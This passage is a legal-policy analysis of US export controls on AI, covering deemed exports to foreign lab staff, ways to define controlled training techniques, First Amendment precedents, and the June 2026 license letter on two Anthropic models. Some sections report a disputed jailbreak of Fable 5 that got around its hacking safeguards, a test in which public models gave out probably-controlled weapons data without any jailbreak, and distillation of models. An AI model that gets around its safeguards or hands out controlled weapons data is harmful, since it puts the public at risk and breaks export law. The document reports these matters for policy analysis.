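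The rule also protected techniques in one place. Overseas data centers that wanted to import large quantities of chips on easier terms had to meet a list of security conditions. One was to treat "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as highly sensitive information, in the same category as the weights of advanced models. Another was to vet anyone allowed into the data center unescorted. They had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, and to look more closely at any continuing ties of people who had worked for a company based in one.

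So BIS knew that training techniques were worth guarding, and was willing to make companies vet staff who might have access to them. But companies took on these conditions in exchange for access to chips, and a lab in San Francisco would not have needed a license under 4E091 to explain a technique to a foreign employee.

#### Non-enforcement and removal

Labs never had to comply with any of this. The main requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement took a year and a half. In the meantime, the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS's website still listed a provision on foreign-made model weights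 in August 2026. This left companies unsure about the parts of the rule that repeated earlier BIS guidance.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a new regulation on advanced chips. It kept a few provisions, including a license exception for chip manufacturing, but removed 4E091. Since then, no entry on the list has been specific to model weights.

### Foreign staff under the chip rules

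The November 2026 regulation was the latest in a series that began in October 2022. In 2022, BIS aimed to keep advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, from foreign militaries and intelligence services that might use them to develop weapons or run mass surveillance. A year later it extended the controls to more countries. It also added paragraphs to nine entries to identify the products that contained controlled chips, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains.

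The advanced-chip requirements that BIS introduced in 2022 cover chip technology as well as chips. They could have greatly increased deemed export licensing at American chip companies, but BIS generally exempted deemed exports from them. Older national security controls on chip technology have no such general exemption. A Chinese engineer at an American chip designer may therefore need a license for one part of her work and not for another, depending on which control applies.

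The newest regulation covers computing power outside the United States. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could get around the chip controls by renting time in foreign data centers. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to 2,500 chips that each score 4,800. BIS also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion too high.

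None of the changes listed in the regulation's summary concerns foreign employees in the United States. The tests depend on where a data center's customers are headquartered and where the chips are going. BIS does not mean "customers" to include a Chinese engineer who uses a cluster in California as an employee of an American lab.

The regulation lists "algorithmic theft" among the things a hostile country might do with advanced AI. BIS responded to that danger by limiting the country's access to computing power, but it did not add an entry for the algorithms.

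### When a model's answer is controlled technology

Even an AI lab with no chip designs may be able to produce controlled technology on demand with its models. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export law already applies to some of what AI models write. The definitions in both the EAR and the State Department's weapons rules (ITAR) depend on what the information is for, not on whether a person or a machine produced it. A usable design for a missile guidance system would be just as dangerous if it came from a chatbot as if it came from a stolen document.

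The article reports a test by the Law Reform Institute and an expert who had classified weapons technology for the State Department. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as controlled technical data under ITAR. Nobody tested the answers by building anything from them, and the institute did not disclose which weapons categories it tested.

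The article concludes that if a model's answer is controlled, the company that developed the model and gave the user access is most likely responsible for exporting it, at least when the company keeps the weights private. Civil liability for export violations does not require intent, so proof that a user had deceived the model would not automatically excuse the company.

The most serious objection is that models learn largely from public text. If an answer only repeats a textbook, the technology is already published and the EAR do not cover it. The article replies that a model can combine scattered facts into something new, that some training material may not meet the legal tests for public information, and that a private answer to one user is not itself a publication.

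The first reply is convincing for some answers. A model might use facts from three papers to work out a production procedure that no one has written down. That procedure would not be public even though the facts are, and the test in section 734.7 is whether the technology itself has been available to the public. The last reply is weaker. It shows that a model doesn't publish new information by telling one person about it, but a fact from a textbook remains published even when a model repeats it privately.

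How much controlled technology models produce therefore depends on how often their technical answers go beyond the published literature. The institute's test does not settle this, because the article describes an expert's assessment of the answers but no systematic comparison with published sources. The test also concerned ITAR, whose exclusion for public information is narrower than the EAR's, so an answer that ITAR controls might not be controlled under the EAR's standard of publication. Still, the objection will weaken as models get better at original technical work.

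Companies that run public chatbots would find the rules very hard to follow. Classifying technical information can take an expert several hours, and the result depends on the user's nationality and location, which the user may lie about. Blocking every answer that might be controlled would make the models useless for much legitimate engineering and science. The article calls for guidance from the State Department and BIS, which had not provided any when the article was published.

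Inside a lab, the problem is easier to manage because the employer knows who its staff are. But the information may be more sensitive, because employees often use models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. Suppose the Chinese visa holder is testing one of these models and asks it how to produce a pathogen on the control list. If the answer contains unpublished technology that BIS controls for China, the lab has made a deemed export that needed a license, even though it would not have needed one to teach her how to train the model.

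The article recommends that labs adopt technology control plans, the written access procedures that defense contractors and research universities already use. An AI lab's plan would include detailed logs of employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. The logs would help the lab find violations, but often only after the employee had read the response. To prevent a violation, the lab would have to stop the model from answering or block the employee's access to it.

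## How a license requirement for AI training techniques could be written

To require the San Francisco lab to get a license before explaining its training recipe to the Chinese visa holder, the government would need legal authority over training techniques and a definition of them that engineers could apply in an ordinary meeting. It very probably has the authority already, but the definition is much harder to write.

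### The legal routes

A provision of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. 4817 (reproduced on FindLaw), directs the president to run an interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already controlled. The agencies must invite public comment and consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would stop it from spreading abroad.

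The Commerce Department then sets the controls. It must at least require a license for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, but it may write exceptions. The State Department must propose the same control to the multilateral export control groups. If a group has not adopted it after three years, the agency in charge decides whether the United States should continue alone.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2019), the American chip makers' trade group, interpreted these conditions as placing a heavy burden on BIS. It wanted BIS to show that each control would work and would not harm American research, and not to control any technology that other countries had or were developing. Chinese labs are working on every major part of AI training, so that last condition would leave few techniques that BIS could control. But the statute only requires officials to consider these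 factors. It also exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary court review, so a company that thought officials had weighed the factors badly would struggle to sue.

Foreign availability is also hard to judge when the technology is secret. The San Francisco lab can't tell whether a competitor in Beijing has found the same data mixture. Officials might know more, since the statute lets them use classified intelligence, but the lab could not easily check their conclusion.

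The association reads section 4817 as covering only technology in the legal sense, not software. Under that reading, the section would apply to a spoken explanation of the recipe but not to the source code that implements it. BIS could still control the code under its general power to add entries to the list.

BIS can act more quickly by using a temporary category called 0Y521. The Y is replaced by the letter for the type of item, so a training technique would go under 0E521. An item in this category needs a license for every destination except Canada, and the control lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. In January 2020 BIS used the category for a kind of AI training software. As Aitel recounts in a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, the rule covered software "specially designed" for training a neural network to analyze geospatial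 imagery, such as drone photos. BIS could describe that software by its purpose, but a recipe for a general-purpose language model has no comparably narrow purpose.

The fastest route is an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for specified exports. Section 4817 mentions "informing a person" as a type of interim control, and the Commerce Department used a letter for the two Anthropic models in June 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association recommended such letters, used judiciously, as an alternative to controls on a whole area of technology. Letters also suit training techniques because a private letter could identify a technique by the lab's own project name, which a public rule could hardly do. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with the same technique could still explain it to anyone on its staff.

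#### The ENFORCE Act

Congress could also pass a new law. In May 2024 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have let BIS require licenses for "covered" AI systems and other emerging technologies important to national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) argued that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems, and that an American company could therefore sell its most powerful one to China without applying for a license. The bill would also have let BIS restrict what Americans do, for instance by requiring security checks before an American lab collaborated with one linked to the Chinese military.

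Critics objected to the bill's definition of a covered system. It included systems that "could foreseeably be modified" to perform dangerous tasks well, which Brookings thought could arguably cover most advanced AI. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, noted that the bill also covered systems with "technical similarity" to risky ones, so it might apply to models still in development.

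The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A year later the committee moved forward with a different bill, which concerns sales of advanced chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026).

BIS probably doesn't need new legislation to control training techniques. A training recipe already meets the legal definition of "technology", and fits it better than a finished AI system does. BIS also wrote its control-list entry for model weights without the ENFORCE Act. No court tested that entry, but *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that the legal authority behind it remained in place after the entry was removed.

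### The 2018 consultation

BIS first asked the public how it should control AI as an emerging technology in November 2018. Its advance notice listed 14 broad categories of technology, including biotechnology, robotics, hypersonics and brain-computer interfaces. Under AI, the notice named whole subfields, such as reinforcement learning and natural language processing, and everyday uses like scheduling and game playing. It proposed no control list entries. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson who described the exercise as "largely informational."

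Chip and internet companies asked BIS to exempt their staff. In its *Comments on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), the Internet Association, which represented companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, opposed any new controls on deemed exports to employees. It argued that a license requirement often works as a ban because hiring and research decisions move too fast to wait for a license.

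The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted an exemption for full-time regular employees. It argued that Congress had worried about what other countries might do with American technology, not about foreign staff at American companies. It also raised the problem of a foreign employee who had invented the newly controlled technology. BIS can't control what she already knows, but her employer might need a license to show her a colleague's improvements to her method.

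Universities were less alarmed, because BIS had said it would leave fundamental research alone. In COGR's *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), five higher education associations asked BIS to define new controls by specific technical parameters and to avoid open-ended phrases such as "capable for use with". They warned that a control would fail if exporters needed non-public knowledge of military applications. Universities were more concerned about joint work with companies. Stanford's director of export compliance told Axios that his university and others like it had policies of refusing export-controlled work so that students of every nationality could take part in research.

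In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) made the most direct case against such a requirement. Writing as director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he thought it impractical to list the algorithms, architectures, weights and datasets that make up AI. If BIS used a vague term instead, he predicted, conscientious researchers would share too little and "the brazen" would exploit the ambiguity. He preferred controls on chipmaking equipment, which is large, costly and easy to define.

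Matheny was too pessimistic about weights, which BIS later described in a single entry. But his objection remains strong for techniques, because an engineer may mention one in passing without noticing that she has disclosed anything controlled.

Some experts supported new controls, including Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who told Axios that they could prolong an American lead in technologies that are hard to replicate. Model weights and chips are harder to replicate than a training method that anyone competent could copy after hearing it once.

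BIS never turned the AI category into a general control. It adopted a narrow rule on geospatial software in 2020 and concentrated on chips from 2022. When it later added a control list entry for model weights, it exempted permanent regular employees, much as chip makers had asked six years earlier.

### Proposals to control algorithmic insights

The recent case for controlling training techniques comes largely from people worried about what advanced AI could do in anyone's hands, not only China's. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that algorithmic secrets could let malicious actors train powerful models with fewer resources, and that governments and developers may need to restrict what anyone publishes. It lists possible legal models, including export controls on weapons technology and the rules for classified information, and asks what drawbacks each would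 have.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit research that makes AI training more efficient. It argues that governments can limit dangerous training by limiting large chip clusters, but only while such training needs them. Those limits would stop working if better algorithms let someone train with a few chips, or with small clusters scattered across many places. The proposal cites deemed exports as a precedent, because American law already requires permission before some kinds of knowledge can be shared. The precedent is only partial, since the ban is meant to stop anyone from discovering a technique and not just to control who may learn it.

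*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests preventing the spread of existing algorithms and data, but concedes that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure. The closest precedent it finds for an international control on a category of software is from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, added "intrusion software" to its list. But security researchers were surprised to find that the control covered tools they used for defense, according to *Comments on the Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) from CDT, a digital rights group. They got exemptions only after three years of argument.

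A narrower proposal is to stop the sale to Chinese labs of specialized training data built by American firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that policymakers can do this under existing law. This would be easier to administer than a control on techniques, because a sale has a product, a buyer and a contract. It would not affect what an American lab tells its own staff about how it mixes its data.

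### Three possible definitions

A control on techniques could define them by the size of the model they help to train, by how much they improve efficiency, or by whether the company keeps them secret. Five examples show how these definitions differ:

- **A learning-rate schedule.** The learning rate sets how far a model's weights move at each step of training, and the schedule sets how that rate changes during the run.
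- **A data mixture.** This is the proportion of code, books, web pages and other material in the training data.
- **A reinforcement learning recipe.** It specifies the tasks a model practices on, how the lab scores its attempts, and when training should stop.
- **A failed approach.** An engineer knows that a promising idea stops working in large models.
- **A rediscovered method.** A second lab independently finds what the first has been keeping secret.

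The table assumes that nobody has published any of the five.

| Example | Used to train a model above 10^26 operations | Halves the computation needed | Kept secret by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | Yes, however routine | Usually no | Yes |
| Data mixture | Yes | Depends on the test | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning recipe | Yes | Often impossible to say | Yes |
| Failed approach | Usually no | No | Yes, if it is "technology" at all |
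| Rediscovered method | Depends on each lab's models | Yes, at both labs | Depends on each lab's secrecy |

#### A compute threshold

BIS could control unpublished techniques for training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold it used in its old entry for model weights. Universities and most start-ups would stay far below that threshold.

BIS normally limits a technology entry to what is "required", meaning whatever is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. Here that level would be an amount of computation. A method for synchronizing tens of thousands of chips might qualify, but a data mixture would not, because a lab can use 10^26 operations to train on any mixture, good or bad. To cover the mixture, BIS would have to control every technique "used" in the training run, including a learning-rate schedule that any experienced engineer could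 have guessed.

Timing would also be a problem because labs usually test ideas on small models first. The visa holder could help develop a technique in experiments a thousand times below the threshold, and the lab would then need a license to keep discussing it with her once it used the technique in a training run above the threshold. BIS could prevent this by covering techniques "intended for" large models, but that would cover most of the small experiments at a frontier lab.

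The definition would also miss some of the best techniques. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed to train a model, from 1.5 × 10^26 operations to 0.75 × 10^26. Neither the model nor the method would then be controlled. The definition would usually miss failed approaches too, because the lab didn't use them in the final run, even though hearing about one could save a rival months.

If one lab uses a method above the threshold and a second lab rediscovers it but uses it only on small models, only the second lab could explain the method to foreign nationals without a license. BIS could avoid this inconsistency by covering every method that any lab has used above the threshold. But then the second lab might break the law without any way of knowing, because the first lab's use is secret.

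#### An efficiency factor

The second definition is based on a technique's value. BIS might control any unpublished technique that at least halves the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. A major change in architecture could qualify, but most learning-rate schedules would not.

But a good recipe may consist of many small improvements. If each of ten techniques makes training 8 percent more efficient, together they make it about 2.2 times as efficient (1.08^10 ≈ 2.16). The full recipe would be controlled, but none of the ten techniques would be on its own. If BIS applied the test to each technique, the full recipe might need no license, even if it were the most valuable thing in the lab. If BIS applied the test to the whole recipe, it would have to decide how many of the ten techniques an employee could explain to a foreign colleague before the lab needed a license.

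The size of an improvement also depends on how the lab measures it. A training mixture with more code might cut the computation needed to reach a certain score on a programming test by two-thirds and do nothing for translation. A reinforcement learning recipe might give a model a skill that no amount of its earlier training would have produced, leaving no ratio to calculate. Gains found in small models can also shrink or disappear in large ones. To measure the improvement properly at full scale, the lab would have to train its largest model again without the technique, which no company would do. BIS would therefore have to rely on the lab's own estimates, and the lab would have a reason to report a figure just below the threshold for requiring a license.

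BIS would also have to specify the baseline that a technique must improve on. If the baseline were fixed, an ordinary up-to-date training recipe would exceed the threshold in under a year at the rate of progress that the RAND study cites. The best published method is a better baseline because it improves as the field advances, much as the old threshold for weights could rise with the best published model. A method that two labs discovered independently would then stay controlled at both until someone published it. Knowledge of a failed approach would never be controlled under either baseline, because it saves research effort but doesn't make any training run more efficient.

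#### Whatever the company keeps secret

Under the third definition, BIS would control any training technique that a lab protects as a secret, so the companies would decide what is covered. This would be the easiest rule to apply, because labs already decide which documents to restrict and which projects to hide from most of their staff. It is also the only one of the three definitions that could cover a failed approach. But the regulations define technology as information "necessary" to develop an item, and a developer can manage without knowing what failed, though at greater cost. BIS would have to specify in the entry whether information about failed approaches qualifies.

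But the definition covers far too much. Companies keep a lot of information secret because it is embarrassing or commercially useful. A start-up's method for training a small model to sort invoices would need the same license as a frontier lab's best reinforcement learning recipe. It is hard to see how officials could find everything the definition covers "essential to the national security", as section 4817 requires.

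Requiring licenses only for techniques that a lab treats as confidential would also discourage the secrecy the government wants. A lab could reduce its licensing burden by marking fewer documents as restricted. If two labs discovered the same method, and one guarded it while the other let staff discuss it with visitors, only the lab that guarded it would need a license.

#### Combining them

BIS could avoid some of these problems by combining parts of the definitions. It might name a few subjects, such as data mixtures and reinforcement learning recipes, and control only unpublished details that a company restricts to certain staff. The rule would apply only to companies that have trained a model above a compute threshold. That would leave out invoice-sorting start-ups and textbook knowledge. It would still cover efficient techniques that brought a company's next model below the threshold,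 because the threshold would apply to its past models. A company could still avoid the license requirement by restricting fewer details, so BIS would probably also have to set a minimum level of protection, as it did for overseas data centers under the AI Diffusion Rule.

This is the most workable version, though engineers would still have to make awkward judgments about how much detail they may give a colleague. It would also cover so few companies that BIS might find it simpler to write to each of them.

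### The effect of publication

A lab could end the license requirement for any technique by publishing it, and so could a competitor, including a Chinese one, that had discovered the same method.

A lab would be unlikely to publish its best technique to avoid license applications, but it might publish one of moderate value, particularly if the people who understood it best were foreign nationals. A control meant to restrict a few employees' access would then make some knowledge available to everyone, including people in China. Labs already have strong commercial reasons to keep outsiders from learning the techniques that stay secret, so a license requirement would add only a restriction on which insiders may learn them.

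To close this gap, the government would have to restrict publication itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions two legal models. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but it would not cover a lab that never applies for a patent on its training techniques. The "born secret" doctrine in atomic energy law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Extending that doctrine to AI would require a new statute and raise serious free speech questions.

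### The free speech objection

Courts considered those questions in the 1990s, when the government controlled encryption. The State Department's weapons rules classified encryption as a "defense article" until 1996, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one in May 1999. It held that source code can be speech, since programmers use it to communicate ideas, and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel objected especially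 to the officials' nearly unlimited discretion and to the lack of firm deadlines and court review. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it gave the government more room to regulate code because of what it does when run. The government would still have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The court sent the case back for reconsideration under the relaxed export rules.

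The government's main reply in both cases was that it was regulating what encryption software could do, not trying to suppress ideas about cryptography. That reply is weaker for a training technique, because an engineer who explains a data mixture to a colleague in plain English is not handing over a working program. Her explanation is closer to ordinary speech than Bernstein's code was.

The publication exclusion would give the government a better answer to a First Amendment challenge. Bernstein and Junger wanted to address the public, and the rules restricted them. A lab that keeps its training recipe secret doesn't want to publish it, though the EAR would let it do so at any time. The license requirement would restrict only private transfers of commercial know-how to particular people. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit accepted controls on technical data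 about weapons, as long as the data related directly and significantly to items on the munitions list. Cremean expects courts to keep upholding agencies' export decisions.

A clear published rule would be easier to defend than an is-informed letter, which relies on the kind of official discretion that troubled the *Bernstein* panel. The statute's limits on court review would make that problem worse. If the government tried to stop labs from publishing their techniques, it would lose its best answer to the free speech objection.

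## The June 2026 license requirement on two Anthropic models

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

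Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic intended it only for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, is built on Mythos but has safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking.

### Eighteen days

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's account. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting the models, including by deemed export, to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reported that the company could apply through BIS's usual online portal and that the requirement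 would last until BIS revised or rescinded it.

A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, in a story that also ran in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign persons, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, and left its older models running.

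Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its main provision, which removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

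The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the second letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement on Fable 5. Read literally, the letter meant that for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use the more dangerous model without a license, but not the version with safeguards.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose any malicious use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The department reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next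 day.

The table shows who needed a license at each stage.

| Recipient and model | From June 12 | From June 26 | From June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff, Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Approved organizations and their foreign staff, Mythos 5 | Yes, for foreign persons | No | No |
| Other foreign persons, Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any foreign person, Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

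### Which employees the letter covered

Published accounts differed on which employees needed a license. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered "any foreign national". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, referred to the company's "non-citizen employees", and Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, described access as limited to "US nationals". Under any of these descriptions, an employee with a green card would seem to lose access.

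The letter almost certainly did not cover green card holders. Lutnick put "foreign person" in quotation marks, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reads this as the term defined in section 772.1 of the EAR, which excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore have kept using Mythos 5 at Anthropic's offices. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off access for its "foreign-person employees", which suggests that the company applied the legal definition. But Anthropic had only 90 minutes to act and might well have been more cautious than the law required.

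For everyone else, the letter was much stricter than an ordinary deemed export control, because it applied to every country. Of the five colleagues in the earlier example, only the Chinese visa holder would need a license for a recipe controlled for China and India. Under the June letter, the Chinese-born Canadian and the Indian with British residency would have needed one too. If the aim was to keep the models from Chinese military intelligence, it is hard to see why the letter required a license for a British engineer on a work visa but not for a Chinese citizen with a green card.

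### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick gave Anthropic little explanation. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Officials were more specific with the press. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a possible "jailbreak" of Fable 5, meaning a way around its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026)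 reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could happen within a few weeks. This reason would better explain a temporary ban, because on that view even a limited jailbreak might be worth stopping for a while.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, and no tester had found a way to defeat them broadly. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model completely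 resistant to jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

Some outside evidence supports Anthropic. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that jailbreaks can't be fully fixed and that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities. The government did not restrict those models. People close to the matter also told the newspaper that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved its launch days earlier.

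But Anthropic had argued that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, so officials had reason to worry about a way to reach its abilities through Fable. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. If true, the report would fit Lutnick's stated concern about military intelligence better than the jailbreak does.

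Critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. The administration denied any connection, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the two disputes.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department. These statements do not establish how dangerous the jailbreak was.

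### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1), from the part of the 2018 act on emerging technologies, allows interim controls. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

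Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the use of section 4817. In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because is-informed letters, unlike license applications, don't need sign-off from other departments. That explains how BIS can send a letter quickly, but it does not answer the representatives' question about how a technology becomes eligible for this kind of control.

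The other provision is an awkward basis for a worldwide ban. Is-informed letters usually concern sales to particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and section 744.22 concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that fear to cover every foreign person. The government could argue that someone in Canada might pass access on to someone in China, but the letter did not restrict Americans, who could do the same.

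### Whether using a model is an export

Even if both provisions applied, the government also had to treat the model as controlled technology and remote use of the model as a release in order to extend the license requirement to ordinary users.

Mayer Brown called the first step novel. BIS had previously written a control for model weights, but not for a model itself. Under the EAR's definition, technology must relate to an item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The definition lists "models" as a form of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and was not written with chatbots in mind.

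The weights fit the definition more easily, and Rozenshtein considers them the natural target for an export control. But customers use the model through an interface and never receive the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls. A control on weights alone would therefore have little effect on the public and would mainly restrict employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

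The second step is harder to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. When it revised its definitions in 2016, BIS also explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but does not see its weights, architecture or code.

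The government's best reply is about "distillation", in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the model. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, which the deemed export rule leaves out even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to source code. It would be strange to count laborious extraction as a release for models but not for object code.

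Congress also seems to have doubted that BIS had this power. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

The same essay suggests that Anthropic had another defense, because the EAR do not cover widely distributed software, and Fable was available to the public. This defense is weaker than the first and conflicts with it, because if customers never receive the model when they use it, Anthropic has not distributed it to them.

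These objections are weaker for foreign employees than for customers. An engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives technology. A colleague who only types questions into an internal version of the model is in much the same position as a customer, unless an answer contains controlled information. The letter did not distinguish between these two kinds of employees.

### The lawsuit and the search for a general rule

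No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 to run its platform. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the order. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated rather than suing.

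Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier floated going much further, by barring foreign employees at American labs from using frontier models. Industry objections reportedly kept the idea out of an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. If the report is accurate, it seems less likely that the license requirement covered Anthropic's staff by accident in drafting.

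The executive order instead set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected more rules on releases. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. By August the White House had a framework for the models covered by the order but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Axios' sources described it as a way for companies to cooperate voluntarily before release. Because the framework is unpublished and concerns releases, it would be of little help to a lab that wants to know when its foreign staff might need a license.

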